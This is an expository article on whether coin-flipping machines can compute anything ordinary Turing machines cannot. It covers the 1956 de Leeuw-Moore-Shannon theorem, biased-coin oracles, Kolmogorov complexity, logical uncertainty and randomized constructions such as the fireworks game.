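# Can randomness add computability? Coin flips, algorithmic randomness and uncertainty about mathematical facts

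## The question and the ideas it rests on

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step mechanical procedure can solve. These procedures are normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. In a March 2011 question titled *Can randomness add computability?*, a contributor to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, asked whether a procedure that flips coins could yield what is effectively a definite function, yet one that no ordinary program computes. This question was narrower than whether coins break the usual limits at all. Some people had already suggested that they do, because a long run of flips gives a patternless string that no short program would print. But that string changes with each run, whereas a function gives each input one definite output. One way to make the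 contributor's question precise is to let a program consult a tape of coin flips and require its output on input n to equal g(n) with a probability approaching 1, where g is a fixed function that no ordinary program computes.

### Machines, oracles and coins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* informally describes a mechanical procedure as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could carry out in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one, the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some runs halt and others go on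 forever. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output on every input. (Older writers call such functions "recursive".) The Church-Turing thesis asserts that every function a person could calculate by rote is computable in Turing's sense. Nobody can prove it the way one proves a theorem about machines, because the idea of calculating by rote is informal, but every rival attempt at an exact definition has picked out the same functions.

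Numbers can be computable too. π is computable because a machine can print its decimal digits one after another for as long as anyone likes. Most real numbers are not computable, because programs can be listed first, second, third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are too many real numbers to list this way.

The best-known uncomputable function takes a program and an input and outputs whether the program ever halts on that input. Computing it is called the halting problem. Suppose a program H solved it for every program and input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about that run, so H is wrong about D, and no such H exists.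 If a program does halt, anyone can find that out by running it and waiting, but waiting can never establish that a program will run forever.

Only an infinite family of questions can be uncomputable. Whether one particular program halts is a yes-or-no question, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. The halting problem is uncomputable because no single program answers this question correctly for every program.

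Turing also studied what a machine could do if it were given answers it could not compute itself. An oracle is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that a machine may consult while it runs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare it to a book of answers in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. If the nth bit records whether the nth program halts, a machine with this oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary machines, but not for machines that have the same oracle, because the argument about D applies to them unchanged. A run that halts takes finitely many steps, so it looks up only finitely many of the oracle's bits.

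A probabilistic Turing machine has an endless supply of fair coin flips. We can describe it as a machine that flips a coin at each step to choose between two rules, or as an ordinary machine with an extra tape already filled with coin flips. The two descriptions are equivalent, and in the second, the flips are an oracle whose contents are random. Because the output can vary from run to run, we describe it by the probability, over the flips, that the machine prints a given result.

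The classic treatment is *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), by de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, including Claude Shannon. Phillips's slides on that paper, *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, go through its example machines. One prints the result of its first flip and nothing more, so two runs disagree half the time. Another flips until it gets a 0, then prints 0. It succeeds with probability 1 but not with certainty, because an endless run of 1s is possible, though it has probability zero.

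A third example shows why the coin should be fair. This machine finds the proportion of 1s among its first 100 flips, then its first 10,000, then its first 1,000,000, and each time prints one more binary digit of the latest proportion. With more flips, the proportion converges to the coin's bias. So if the digits of the bias encoded the halting oracle, flipping and counting would recover the oracle. It would be odd to credit chance with that, since the information was in the coin from the start. A fair coin avoids this problem because its bias, one half, encodes nothing about halting.

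### Arithmetic and its gaps

Many questions with fixed answers are about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for these numbers. It has rules for adding one, addition and multiplication, along with induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number. A program can check whether a proof from these axioms is correct, so a program can also list every theorem of PA by checking all possible proofs in turn.

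By the general form of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives another theory of the same kind, which leaves a different sentence undecided. A completion of PA is a consistent extension of PA that proves or refutes every arithmetical sentence. Completions exist, but by Gödel's theorem no program can list the axioms of one.

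A Π1 statement (read "pi-one") is a claim that every number has a certain property, where a program can check whether any given number has it. An example is Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4 = 2 + 2, then 6 = 3 + 3, then 8 = 3 + 5, and so on, halting at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly if this program never halts. Every Π1 statement can be converted in the same way into a claim that some program never halts. Conversely, every claim that a program never halts is a Π1 statement, because it means that for every number t the program is still running after t steps.

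If a Π1 statement is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can refute the statement by verifying that counterexample through calculation. So if PA can neither prove nor refute a Π1 statement, no counterexample exists and the statement is true.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity gives an exact meaning to the "patternless string" in the MathOverflow question. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity K(x) of a string x as the length in bits of the shortest program, counting any input it needs, that prints x and then halts. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The first million binary digits of π look random but also have low complexity, because a short fixed program can print any requested number of digits, and specifying the number one million takes only about 20 bits. A program can print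 any string by quoting it in full, so a string's complexity is never much greater than its length.

The definition depends on the choice of programming language, but only to a limited extent. Putting a translator in front of a program written in one language turns it into a program in another, and the translator has a fixed length. Switching languages therefore changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but for a short string it can be much larger than K(x) itself, and Grünwald and Vitányi caution that simply stating the exact complexity of a particular string does not mean very much.

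How common are strings with no short description? Counting programs gives the answer. There is one program of length 0 (the empty one), there are at most 2 of length 1, at most 4 of length 2, and so on. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is therefore at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string before it halts, so fewer than 2^(n−c) strings have complexity below n − c. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the fraction of them with complexity below n − c is less than 2^(n−c) / 2^n = 2^(−c).

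For n = 100 and c = 10, fewer than 2^90 (about 1.24 × 10^27) of the 2^100 (about 1.27 × 10^30) 100-bit strings have complexity below 90. That is less than one in 1,024, so 100 flips of a fair coin will produce a string of complexity at least 90 with probability above 99.9%. The bound holds in every programming language because the argument depends only on how many programs there are, although which strings are exceptions depends on the language.

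A finite string is algorithmically random if its complexity is close to its length. Under the standard definition, due to Per Martin-Löf, an infinite sequence is algorithmically random if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out.

No program can compute K. If one existed, a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print such a string. A program can still approach K(x) from above by running all shorter programs in parallel and noting whenever one of them prints x and halts, but it has no general way to determine when to stop. The sentence "this string has complexity at least 90" is a Π1 statement, because it means that no program shorter than 90 bits ever prints the string and halts.

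### Uncertainty about what is already settled

Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) recorded a calculation of π to 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. The digit in place 10^100 is much too far out to calculate, but the definition of π already determines it. A person who wonders whether it is a 7 lacks no information about the world, only the result of a calculation they cannot do. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Uncertainty about whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday is empirical, and checking a weather record removes it. An observation could reveal the digit of π only if the thing observed somehow contained the calculation.

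The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how long uncertainty about a mathematical fact can last. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day with several independent proof checkers. The hypothesis was just as true in 1900, so mathematicians who doubted it then were uncertain about a fact that was already fixed.

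In a deterministic universe, everything that happens, including the fall of every coin, follows from the laws and the exact starting state. A reasoner who knows both may still be unable to say whether a given coin lands heads, because working it out takes more calculation than it can manage. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a reasoner, certain of the one mathematical description that fits its universe but uncertain of most of what that description implies. (It might also be unsure where in the universe it is, which is a separate problem.) Programmers face the same situation on a smaller scale. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, presents work by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on reasoners that know a program and the language it is written in but not its output.

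Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it requires people to act on every logical implication of what they know. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking, a philosopher who took up Savage's problem in 1967, observed that it arises for logical consequence in general, not just for digits of π.

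### Where chance might come in

"Does randomness help?" can mean at least six things here, and an answer to one of them need not carry over to the others.

The MathOverflow contributor asked about computing a single function or infinite sequence that is fixed before anyone flips a coin. The computation succeeds if it produces that function or sequence with high probability, or at least with probability above zero. De Leeuw and colleagues proved the theorem that answers this version of the question.

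Many tasks have more than one correct answer. For example, if the task is "Print a 100-bit string of complexity at least 90", two runs may print different strings as long as both qualify. Logicians call such a task a mass problem. In *Probabilistic algorithms in computability theory*, Bienvenu (2013) treats mass problems separately from computing one fixed sequence. This separation is natural because the objection that coins give a different result every time doesn't apply when different results are acceptable.

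Randomness could also be used to choose axioms for a theory instead of steps for a machine. PA leaves some sentences undecided, so one could add axioms to it at random. For example, one could flip a coin 100 times and add the axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least 90. By the counting argument, this axiom is very probably true, but that doesn't settle whether it would help anyone prove something worth knowing.

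Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements involves no coin flips. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* suggests a probability of roughly 10% that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, for a reasoner who has noticed that the digits of π tend to be evenly spread. The digit is not a matter of chance, so the probability measures only the reasoner's ignorance. One could ask what rules such probabilities should obey even in a world without random devices.

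Coin flips serve a different purpose in choosing actions, which is to make them unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose move the opponent can predict will lose. If the player picks each move with probability one third, the opponent cannot exploit the choice, whatever they know about the player's habits. This works without the player learning any new fact.

A computable problem may still take longer to solve than anyone can wait, and coin flips might shorten that time without enlarging the class of problems that machines can solve in principle. De Leeuw and colleagues warned that their results concerned infinite sets and sequences, and gave no information about how fast a probabilistic machine performs a finite task.

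## Computing one fixed answer with coin flips

If a probabilistic machine prints one particular infinite sequence with probability greater than zero, then an ordinary machine with no coin can print the same sequence. De Leeuw and colleagues proved this in 1956. Gerald Sacks proved it independently, according to Bienvenu and Porter's *Deep Π^0_1 Classes* (2014).

Sacks's version is equivalent, though it looks a little stronger. As *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) states it, if every oracle in some set of positive probability makes a sequence computable, then the sequence is computable without an oracle. Different oracles in the set might need different programs. But all possible programs can be put in one list, so if each worked with probability zero, the chance that any worked would also be zero. At least one program must therefore work with positive probability, as the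 other version requires.

The proof deals first with machines that are right more than half the time, and then reduces every other case to that one.

### A majority vote over coin sequences

A probabilistic machine can print different outputs on different runs for the same input, so we have to define which function it computes. Gill (1977), in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines*, defined the function's value at each input as the output that occurs with probability greater than 1/2. There can be at most one such output, and if there is none, the function is undefined at that input. Gill reported that, under this definition, machines that flip coins compute only functions that ordinary machines can compute.

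Ord and Kieu, in *Using Biased Coins as Oracles*, describe an ordinary program that replaces the coin. It simulates every possible run in parallel. Whenever the simulated machine calls for a flip, the program splits that run in two, one for each result, and gives each half of the probability. When a run halts, the program adds the run's probability to a total for whatever output it printed. Suppose that on some input the machine behaves like this:

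| First flips | What happens | Probability | Total for 0 so far | Total for 1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | prints 0 after 5 steps | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | prints 1 after 12 steps | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 001 | prints 1 after 40 steps | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 000 | runs forever | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

The first output to appear is 0, which is wrong. After 12 steps the total for 1 is exactly 1/2. The program can't stop yet, because the runs still going have a combined probability of 1/4, and if they all printed 0 there would be a tie. After 40 steps the total for 1 is 5/8. No other output can now catch up, so the program prints 1 and stops. It doesn't need to determine that the last case runs forever, and there is no general method for determining this.

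The same thing happens on every input where the right output has probability above 1/2. The total for that output climbs towards its full probability and passes 1/2 after finitely many steps, while the total for a wrong output never gets there. (Simulating every run can take far longer than making one, but that affects only speed.)

This also answers the question on MathOverflow, where the machine's output on input n had to equal g(n) with probability approaching 1 as n grows. Beyond some input N, that probability stays above 1/2 and the vote gives g(n). The program can store the finitely many earlier values in a table, so g is computable.

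The vote would not work if the machine only had to be correct with probability at least 1/2. A machine that ignores its input and prints the result of one coin flip answers every halting question correctly with probability exactly 1/2, but it doesn't solve the halting problem.

One could also stop requiring a single right output. Dal Lago, Zuppiroli and Gabbrielli (2014), in *Probabilistic Recursion Theory and Implicit Computational Complexity*, treat the whole distribution of outputs as the value of the function. A machine that prints one coin flip then computes an even split between 0 and 1, which no deterministic machine can produce. They found that a natural generalisation of the usual definition of the computable functions describes all the functions that probabilistic machines compute in this sense.

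### When success is rare

A machine might print the right sequence, A, only once in a thousand runs. A run succeeds only if its single tape of flips yields every digit of A. Guessing each digit separately does not work, because the probability of guessing infinitely many digits correctly is zero.

Suppose a program can compute A once it has the answers to ten particular yes-or-no questions, and it guesses those answers by flipping a coin ten times. It succeeds with probability 1/1,024. But the right answers are a fixed string of ten bits, so a programmer could write that string into the program, which would then compute A without the coin.

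Every machine with a positive chance of printing A is nearly of this kind. By Lebesgue's density theorem, there is a finite string σ such that the machine prints A on at least 99% of the tapes that begin with σ.

To see why, call the set of all tapes that begin with a particular finite string a block. We can always cover S with non-overlapping blocks whose total probability is as close to that of S as we like. Suppose S has probability 0.001 and the blocks have total probability 0.00101. If S filled less than 99% of every block, its probability would be less than 0.99 × 0.00101 = 0.0009999, which is below 0.001. So S must fill at least 99% of some block, and σ is the string that defines that block.

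We can build σ into the machine as its first flips and take the rest from the coin. The new machine prints A with probability at least 0.99, so a majority vote over the possible outcomes of the remaining flips gives every digit of A without a coin.

The argument shows that σ exists, but no algorithm can find it in general. Take a machine that flips one coin and prints 000… for a 0 and 111… for a 1. For each program p, let the target be 111… if p halts and 000… if it does not. The machine prints the target with probability 1/2 whatever p is, and the right σ is a single digit. An algorithm that found this digit for every p would solve the halting problem.

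The theorem still holds, because a correct program exists even if nobody can tell which one it is. The same is true for the question of whether one particular program halts.

Another proof covers machines that print an infinite sequence with probability 1, though not always the same sequence. For such a machine, an ordinary program can calculate the probability that the output begins with any given string. Suppose the machine prints A with probability 0.2. The probability that the output agrees with A on its first n digits falls towards 0.2 as n grows, so it eventually drops below 0.3. From then on, adding the right next digit to the first n digits of A gives a string with probability at least 0.2, and adding the wrong one gives a string with probability less than 0.1. A program that is given enough of A's first digits can therefore find the rest by always choosing the more likely digit.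 Bienvenu and Porter cite Kautz's general form of this result, that a sequence is computable exactly when some computable probability distribution gives it positive probability.

The theorem requires the probability to be positive. A machine that copies its flips prints an uncomputable sequence with probability 1, but it prints any particular sequence with probability zero. Ord (2002), in *Hypercomputation*, accepts that such a machine goes beyond ordinary Turing machines, and adds that nobody can harness what it does. The theorem also does not cover tasks with many right answers. The best-known general result for those tasks is weaker. Sacks showed in 1967 that if a random sequence has a positive probability of meeting a condition expressible in the language of arithmetic, then some sequence definable in that language also meets it.

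### Machines that might not stop

If a machine halts on every possible tape, then for each input there is a limit to how many flips it can read, so a simulation can check every case and finish. A machine that halts only with probability 1 may have no such limit. For example, listing all the cases for a machine that flips until it gets a 0 and then prints 0 would take forever. The majority vote doesn't need the full list, because it can stop once the total probability of one answer exceeds 1/2. In this example it stops after the second flip, when the total for 0 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

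A more generous rule, called computing in the limit, lets a machine change each answer finitely many times. This makes machines much more powerful even without coins. For example, a machine can answer a halting question in the limit by printing "runs forever", simulating the program, and changing the answer to "halts" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, though an onlooker may never know that it is final. To see fairly what coins add under this rule, we should therefore compare machines that compute in the limit with coins to those that do so without them.

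Coin flips add nothing here either. Suppose a probabilistic machine converges to the sequence A with positive probability. As before, fixing a suitable prefix of flips raises this probability to at least 0.99. In t steps the machine can read at most t flips, so an ordinary program can run it for t steps on all 2^t possible strings of flips and print whichever digit most of the runs show in place n. It then does the same for t + 1, and so on. As t grows, the proportion of tapes on which the digit in place n has already settled on its correct value rises to a limit of at least 0.99. Once that proportion passes 1/2, most runs show the correct digit at every later stage. The ordinary program therefore also converges to A.

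Set theorists have asked the same question about machines that can continue after infinitely many steps. *Infinite computations with random oracles* shows that an analogue of Sacks's theorem holds for most of the kinds of machine it considers. The exception is machines whose steps run through all the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the analogue for these machines.

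### Coins with an uncomputable bias

The proof also assumed that the coin is fair, and this assumption matters. A bias of 1/3 would be harmless, since the simulation could use the weights 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 1/2 and 1/2. Any other computable bias would also be harmless, because a program can calculate the probability of each run as accurately as it needs to. Mann (1973) proved more generally, in *Probabilistic recursive functions*, that if a computable distribution governs the random elements, then the outputs have a computable distribution too.

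With an uncomputable bias, the program cannot work out the weights and the argument breaks down. The machine can still estimate the bias by counting flips, and Ord and Kieu worked out how many flips are enough. Let p be the probability of heads. The proportion of heads in n tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n) whatever p is. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity strays far from its average, then gives

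probability that the proportion is off by 2^(−k) or more ≤ 2^(2k) / (4n).

Taking n = 2^(j+2k−2) makes the right-hand side 2^(−j). For example, getting within 1/16 of the bias with at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of failure (k = 4, j = 10) takes 2^16 = 65,536 tosses.

But a good estimate does not always determine the digits. Ord and Kieu give the example of a measured proportion of 0.01111111 in binary. If it is accurate to within 1/16, the true bias could be as low as 0.01101111 or as high as 0.10001111, which differ in the first digit. They therefore keep refining the estimate until both a 0 and a 1 appear between the digit they want and the limit of accuracy. An error within that limit can then change later digits, but it cannot carry into the one they want.

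Each refinement can fail, so the procedure uses 2^(j+3k−2) tosses at stage k. The chance of failure at that stage is then at most 2^(−j−k), and over all stages these chances add up to at most 2^(−j). If the binary digits of the bias are eventually all 0s or all 1s, the procedure may never stop, but the bias is then a fraction, and a program can produce its digits without a coin.

With such a coin, a machine can compute anything it could compute with the digits of p as an oracle, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. For every function on the natural numbers, including the one that solves the halting problem, there is a bias that lets a machine compute it this way.

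Santos (1971), in *Computability by probabilistic Turing machines*, had already announced that probabilistic machines can "in some sense" compute any given function. This doesn't contradict the 1956 theorem, because the result depends on probabilities that no program can calculate. Ord and Kieu regard Santos's proof as incomplete because it doesn't show how to get the digits of the bias from approximations of it. That gap seems easy to close if one may choose the bias, for instance by writing each bit of the oracle as 01 or 10, which prevents any run of more than two equal digits.

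The randomness itself adds no computability here. An ordinary machine with the digits of p as an oracle can calculate the probability of every run and take the majority vote, so it computes every function that the machine with the coin computes.

Ord and Kieu also show that no single coin needs an infinitely precise bias. One alternative is to use a series of coins whose rational biases approach p. Each bias is computable, but no program can generate the series with a known rate of convergence, because p would then be computable. Another is to pick a coin at random before each toss. Choosing evenly between coins with biases 0.2 and 0.6 has the same effect as always tossing a coin with bias 0.4, because only the average bias matters. With finitely many coins, this average can be uncomputable only if at least one of the biases or selection probabilities is uncomputable.

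They point out that a bias chosen evenly from all the numbers between 0 and 1 is uncomputable with probability 1, and conclude that it is careless to say that randomness adds no power. This is correct but less useful than it sounds, because the binary digits of such a bias behave exactly like fair coin flips. By Sacks's theorem, the probability that they help compute any particular uncomputable function is zero, so a coin that solves the halting problem needs a bias that is specially chosen rather than random.

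### The Church-Turing thesis and the physical world

Because of the theorem about computable distributions, Mann proposed extending the Church-Turing thesis to calculations that use chance. On this view, anyone who accepts the original thesis should also accept that coin flips don't make any new functions computable, provided that the probabilities are computable.

Some people have a broader thesis in mind. In *physical computability*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Shipman (2000) distinguished the psychological claim that Turing machines capture the idea of an algorithm from the physical claim that they can compute whatever any reliable procedure can. A reliable procedure is one that gives the right result with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Shipman was answering the objection that quantum measurements give random results and so have no bearing on the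 thesis, and argued that an experiment could refute the physical claim if a theory entailed that the experiment would produce a particular uncomputable sequence with probability close to 1.

The 1956 theorem shows that such an experiment would need more than unpredictable results. If a program can calculate the probabilities of all the results, then any one sequence that the experiment produces with positive probability is computable. So the probabilities themselves, or something else about the apparatus, would have to be uncomputable.

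Ord and Kieu looked for a suitable coin in quantum mechanics. One could try to read an oracle from a continuous quantity, such as the distance between two particles, by measuring it ever more finely, but quantum limits on precision might soon prevent finer measurements. Counting random results avoids the problem because no single measurement has to be very accurate. A qubit, a quantum system with two possible results when measured, seems a natural coin because the theory allows the probability of each result to be any real number from 0 to 1.

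Measuring a qubit destroys its state, and quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies of an unknown state, so a physicist would have to prepare a fresh qubit for each toss. The biases could vary a little, as long as their average was right. Ord and Kieu think it quite plausible that some process of this kind has an uncomputable average, because almost all real numbers are uncomputable. But the fact that such numbers are common gives no reason to expect the average to encode the answers to any question anyone wants to ask.

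Preparing qubits with a chosen uncomputable average would be much harder. Ord and Kieu describe an experimenter who adjusts some setting, such as how long an electron spends in a magnetic field. The bias does not vary in direct proportion to the setting, and disturbances from the surroundings also change it. The experimenter would need to know all these effects exactly, which Ord and Kieu consider quite unlikely. The experimenter would also need to know what bias to aim for, and someone who could compute every digit of it would not need the coin.

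The number of tosses would be a serious obstacle too. Ord and Kieu's procedure needs at least 2^47 tosses, about 140 trillion, to read the tenth digit. At a billion tosses a second, this takes about 39 hours. Each further digit multiplies the minimum by eight, so the twentieth would take nearly five million years. A more efficient method could reduce the factor to about four, but the number of tosses would still grow exponentially, and the average bias would have to hold steady throughout.

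Even if someone had such a coin, no finite number of tosses could show that its bias was uncomputable. Any finite record of tosses is consistent with a range of biases, and every such range contains ordinary fractions, which are computable. Checking the coin's answers could expose some errors, such as when the coin indicated that a program runs forever and the program then halted. But if the program kept running, nobody could confirm the answer by waiting. The case for an uncomputable bias would have to rest on a physical theory that predicted it and whose other predictions had been tested and confirmed.

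## Tasks with many right answers

A machine with a fair coin can compute a fixed sequence only if an ordinary machine can compute it too. But many tasks accept more than one answer, and a coin lets a machine do some of these that an ordinary machine can't. The simplest is to print an uncomputable sequence, where any such sequence will do. A machine with a coin does this with probability 1 by copying its flips.

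A mass problem is a set of infinite sequences, and a machine solves it by producing any member of the set. Lists and functions count too, because we can encode them as sequences of 0s and 1s. Half of the proof about fixed answers still works. If a machine succeeds with some positive probability, then fixing a suitable prefix of flips raises that probability to 99%. But the majority vote fails. When the machine copies its flips, half of the runs print 0 in any given place and half print 1. If ties go to 0, the vote gives 000…, which is computable and therefore wrong.

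*The typical Turing degree* (Barmpalias, Day and Lewis, 2011) starts from the fact that the probability that some program can solve a given task from the tape is either 0 or 1. This follows from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov, because changing finitely many flips on a tape never changes what programs can compute from it. A particular program may still succeed with a probability in between.

### Complex strings

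One task with many right answers is to print, for every even length n from 20 upwards, a string of n bits with complexity at least n/2. The list has to be infinite because a program could have any finite list written into it.

No ordinary program can print the whole list. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Then the program and the number one million would together describe the list's string of length one million in little more than 10,000 bits, but the task requires that string to have a complexity of at least 500,000 bits.

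With coins, the machine flips n times and prints the result. Fewer than 2^(n/2) strings have complexity below n/2, so each string fails with probability less than 2^(−n/2). Over the whole list, the probability of any failure is less than

1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512.

The machine therefore gets the entire infinite list right with probability above 99.8%. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, gives a similar example and writes that algorithms fail at it while "a set of dice does a perfect job".

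A machine with coins cannot do this job with probability 1, because of a theorem in Rumyantsev and Shen's *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013). The theorem applies to tasks where every wrong output has a finite part that already makes it wrong. In this example, a single compressible string makes the list wrong. If a machine with coins solved such a task with probability 1, an ordinary program could solve it too. The program would search for flips that make the machine print a first entry, then for further flips that make it print a second, and so on. The machine prints every finite part of this list with positive probability, so an error there would mean that the machine fails with positive probability. For tasks of this kind, coins help only if we accept some risk of failure. In this example, we can make the risk as small as we like by starting the list with longer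 strings.

An ordinary program can also print strings of arbitrarily high complexity by printing every string in turn, but it does not pick out the complex ones. Specifying a particular n-bit string by its place in the list usually takes about n bits, as many as the string itself.

A shorter list would not help much. Suppose a 10,000-bit program printed a list of candidates, each one million bits long, and at least one had complexity 500,000 or more. The program and that candidate's place in the list together describe the candidate, so the place must take about 490,000 bits to specify. The list would therefore need roughly 2^490,000 entries. It would also leave open which entry to choose, a choice that coin flips can make.

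Machines with coins cannot do every task of this kind, however. Bienvenu and Porter show that they cannot produce many complex strings of the same length. For example, no machine with coins has a positive probability of printing, for every n, a set of n different strings of length n + 20 that all have complexity at least n + 10. Each extra string is another chance to include a compressible one, and their theorem shows that no way of using the coin avoids this.

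Another impossible task is to print an infinite sequence in which every block of consecutive digits is complex. Precisely, for some constant c, every block of length m must have complexity at least 0.99m − c. Such sequences exist, but copying coin flips does not produce one, because endless flips will eventually include runs of heads of every length. Bienvenu cites Rumyantsev's 2011 proof that no other method using coins works, even if 0.99 is replaced by a much smaller fraction.

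### Avoiding one value at a time

The next task uses a list of all programs, numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on. The task is to choose, for each m, a number f(m) that differs from the output of program m on input m. If program m never halts on input m, any number will do. No program can compute such an f. If program m computed f, its output on input m would be f(m), but f(m) must differ from that output.

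A machine with coins can pick f(m) at random from m² numbers. At most one of them is wrong, so the pick fails with probability at most 1/m². The picks are independent, so the probability that all of them are right is at least

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If the machine had only m numbers to choose from, the corresponding product up to program N would be (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)…(1 − 1/N) = 1/N, which falls to zero as N grows. More generally, suppose that f(m) must be one of q(m) numbers, where q is computable, never decreases and grows without limit. Bienvenu and Porter prove that, for a suitable numbering of the programs, coins can do the task if the sum of all the fractions 1/q(m) is finite, and cannot if it is infinite. Bienvenu and Patey (2014), in *Diagonally non-computable functions and fireworks*, credit this result to unpublished work by Miller.

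The calculation depends only on how many wrong values there are, not on how hard they are to find, so the same random picks would also avoid the outputs of programs that use the halting oracle.

### The fireworks shop

In some other tasks, the machine has to decide whether to wait for a computation that may never finish. Rumyantsev and Shen explain how coins help by presenting a proof by Peter Gács through a game about a fireworks shop.

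A customer suspects that some of a shop's fireworks are duds. The customer may test them one at a time, but testing a firework uses it up. The customer wins by finding a dud in a test, which is grounds to sue the shop, or by taking home an untested firework that works. The customer loses by taking home a dud or by leaving empty-handed without having found one.

No fixed plan always wins, because the seller might have put the first dud where the plan says to buy. In Bienvenu's random strategy for a shop with n fireworks, the customer picks a number k from 1 to n + 1 uniformly at random, tests the first k − 1 fireworks, and buys the next one if any are left. With three fireworks, the results are as follows.

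| k | First dud is 1st | First dud is 2nd | First dud is 3rd | No duds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses | wins | wins | wins |
| 2 | wins | loses | wins | wins |
| 3 | wins | wins | loses | wins |
| 4 | wins | wins | wins | loses |

A customer who buys before the first dud gets a good firework, and one who planned to buy after it finds the dud in a test. Each column therefore has only one losing value of k, and the customer wins with probability 3/4 whatever the seller has done. With n fireworks the probability is at least n/(n + 1), so 99 fireworks are enough for a 99% chance of winning.

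Choosing each firework after watching the earlier tests gives the seller no advantage over deciding in advance where to put the first dud. Until the purchase, the seller sees only that the customer keeps testing, and after the purchase it is too late to change anything.

### A function that no computable function dominates

A function g dominates f if g(n) is at least as large as f(n) from some n onwards. Every computable function dominates itself, so a function that no computable function dominates must be uncomputable. A machine that can flip coins can produce such a function by playing the fireworks game against every program at once.

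No computable function dominates f if f exceeds each computable function at least once. If some computable g did dominate f, we could raise finitely many of g's early values to get another computable function that f never exceeds.

The function f must beat every function computed by a program that halts on all inputs, but no algorithm can tell which programs those are. To beat program i at the number w, the machine must wait for the program's output on w and make f(w) larger. If the program never gives an output, f(w) never gets a value and the construction fails.

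Bienvenu's version of the construction treats each program as a separate shop. The fireworks are numbers on which f has no value yet, and a dud is a number on which the program never halts. For each program i, the machine picks a random k_i from 1 to 2^(i+1) and then follows these steps:

- To test a number w, it sets f(w) = 0 and runs program i on w in the background while it works on other programs. If program i halts, it tests another unused number.
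- After k_i − 1 successful tests, it buys the next unused number w. It stops all other work, waits for program i to halt on w, and sets f(w) to the output plus one.

If a test never finishes, program i does not halt on every input, so f has no function to exceed. If the machine chooses a suitable number, f exceeds the program's function at w. The machine gets stuck only if the number it chooses is unsuitable.

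Suppose that program 1 squares its input, program 2 never halts, and the machine has picked k_1 = 3 and k_2 = 2. The machine sets f(0) = 0 and tests program 1 on 0, which halts. It sets f(1) = 0 and tests program 2 on 1, which runs in the background forever without delaying the machine. It then sets f(2) = 0 and tests program 1 on 2, which also halts. Program 1 has now passed two tests, so the machine runs it on 3, waits for the output 9 and sets f(3) = 10. If k_2 had been 1, the machine would have waited forever for program 2 to halt on 1.

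The games affect each other, because they draw on the same supply of unused numbers. But Bienvenu and Patey point out that once all the other picks are fixed, at most one value of k_i can get the machine stuck on program i. With a smaller value, the machine would have bought a number on which the program halts. With a larger one, it would have tested the dud instead of buying it. The probability of getting stuck on program i is therefore at most 1/2^(i+1), and over all programs these probabilities add up to at most

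1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

So the machine succeeds at least half the time. Picking k_i from 1 to 2^(i+10) instead would reduce the total risk to 1/1,024.

Bienvenu credits the theorem to Kurtz (1981) and Kautz (1991), but Barmpalias and colleagues trace the idea back to an unpublished manuscript that Martin wrote in 1967. They also show that, with probability 1, any uncomputable sequence that a program can compute from the flips can itself be used to compute a function that no computable function dominates.

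Producing a function that dominates every computable function would be more impressive. Logicians call an oracle "high" if it can compute such a function. Coin flips produce a high oracle with probability zero (Hölzl and Porter, 2019, *Degrees of Randomized Computability*).

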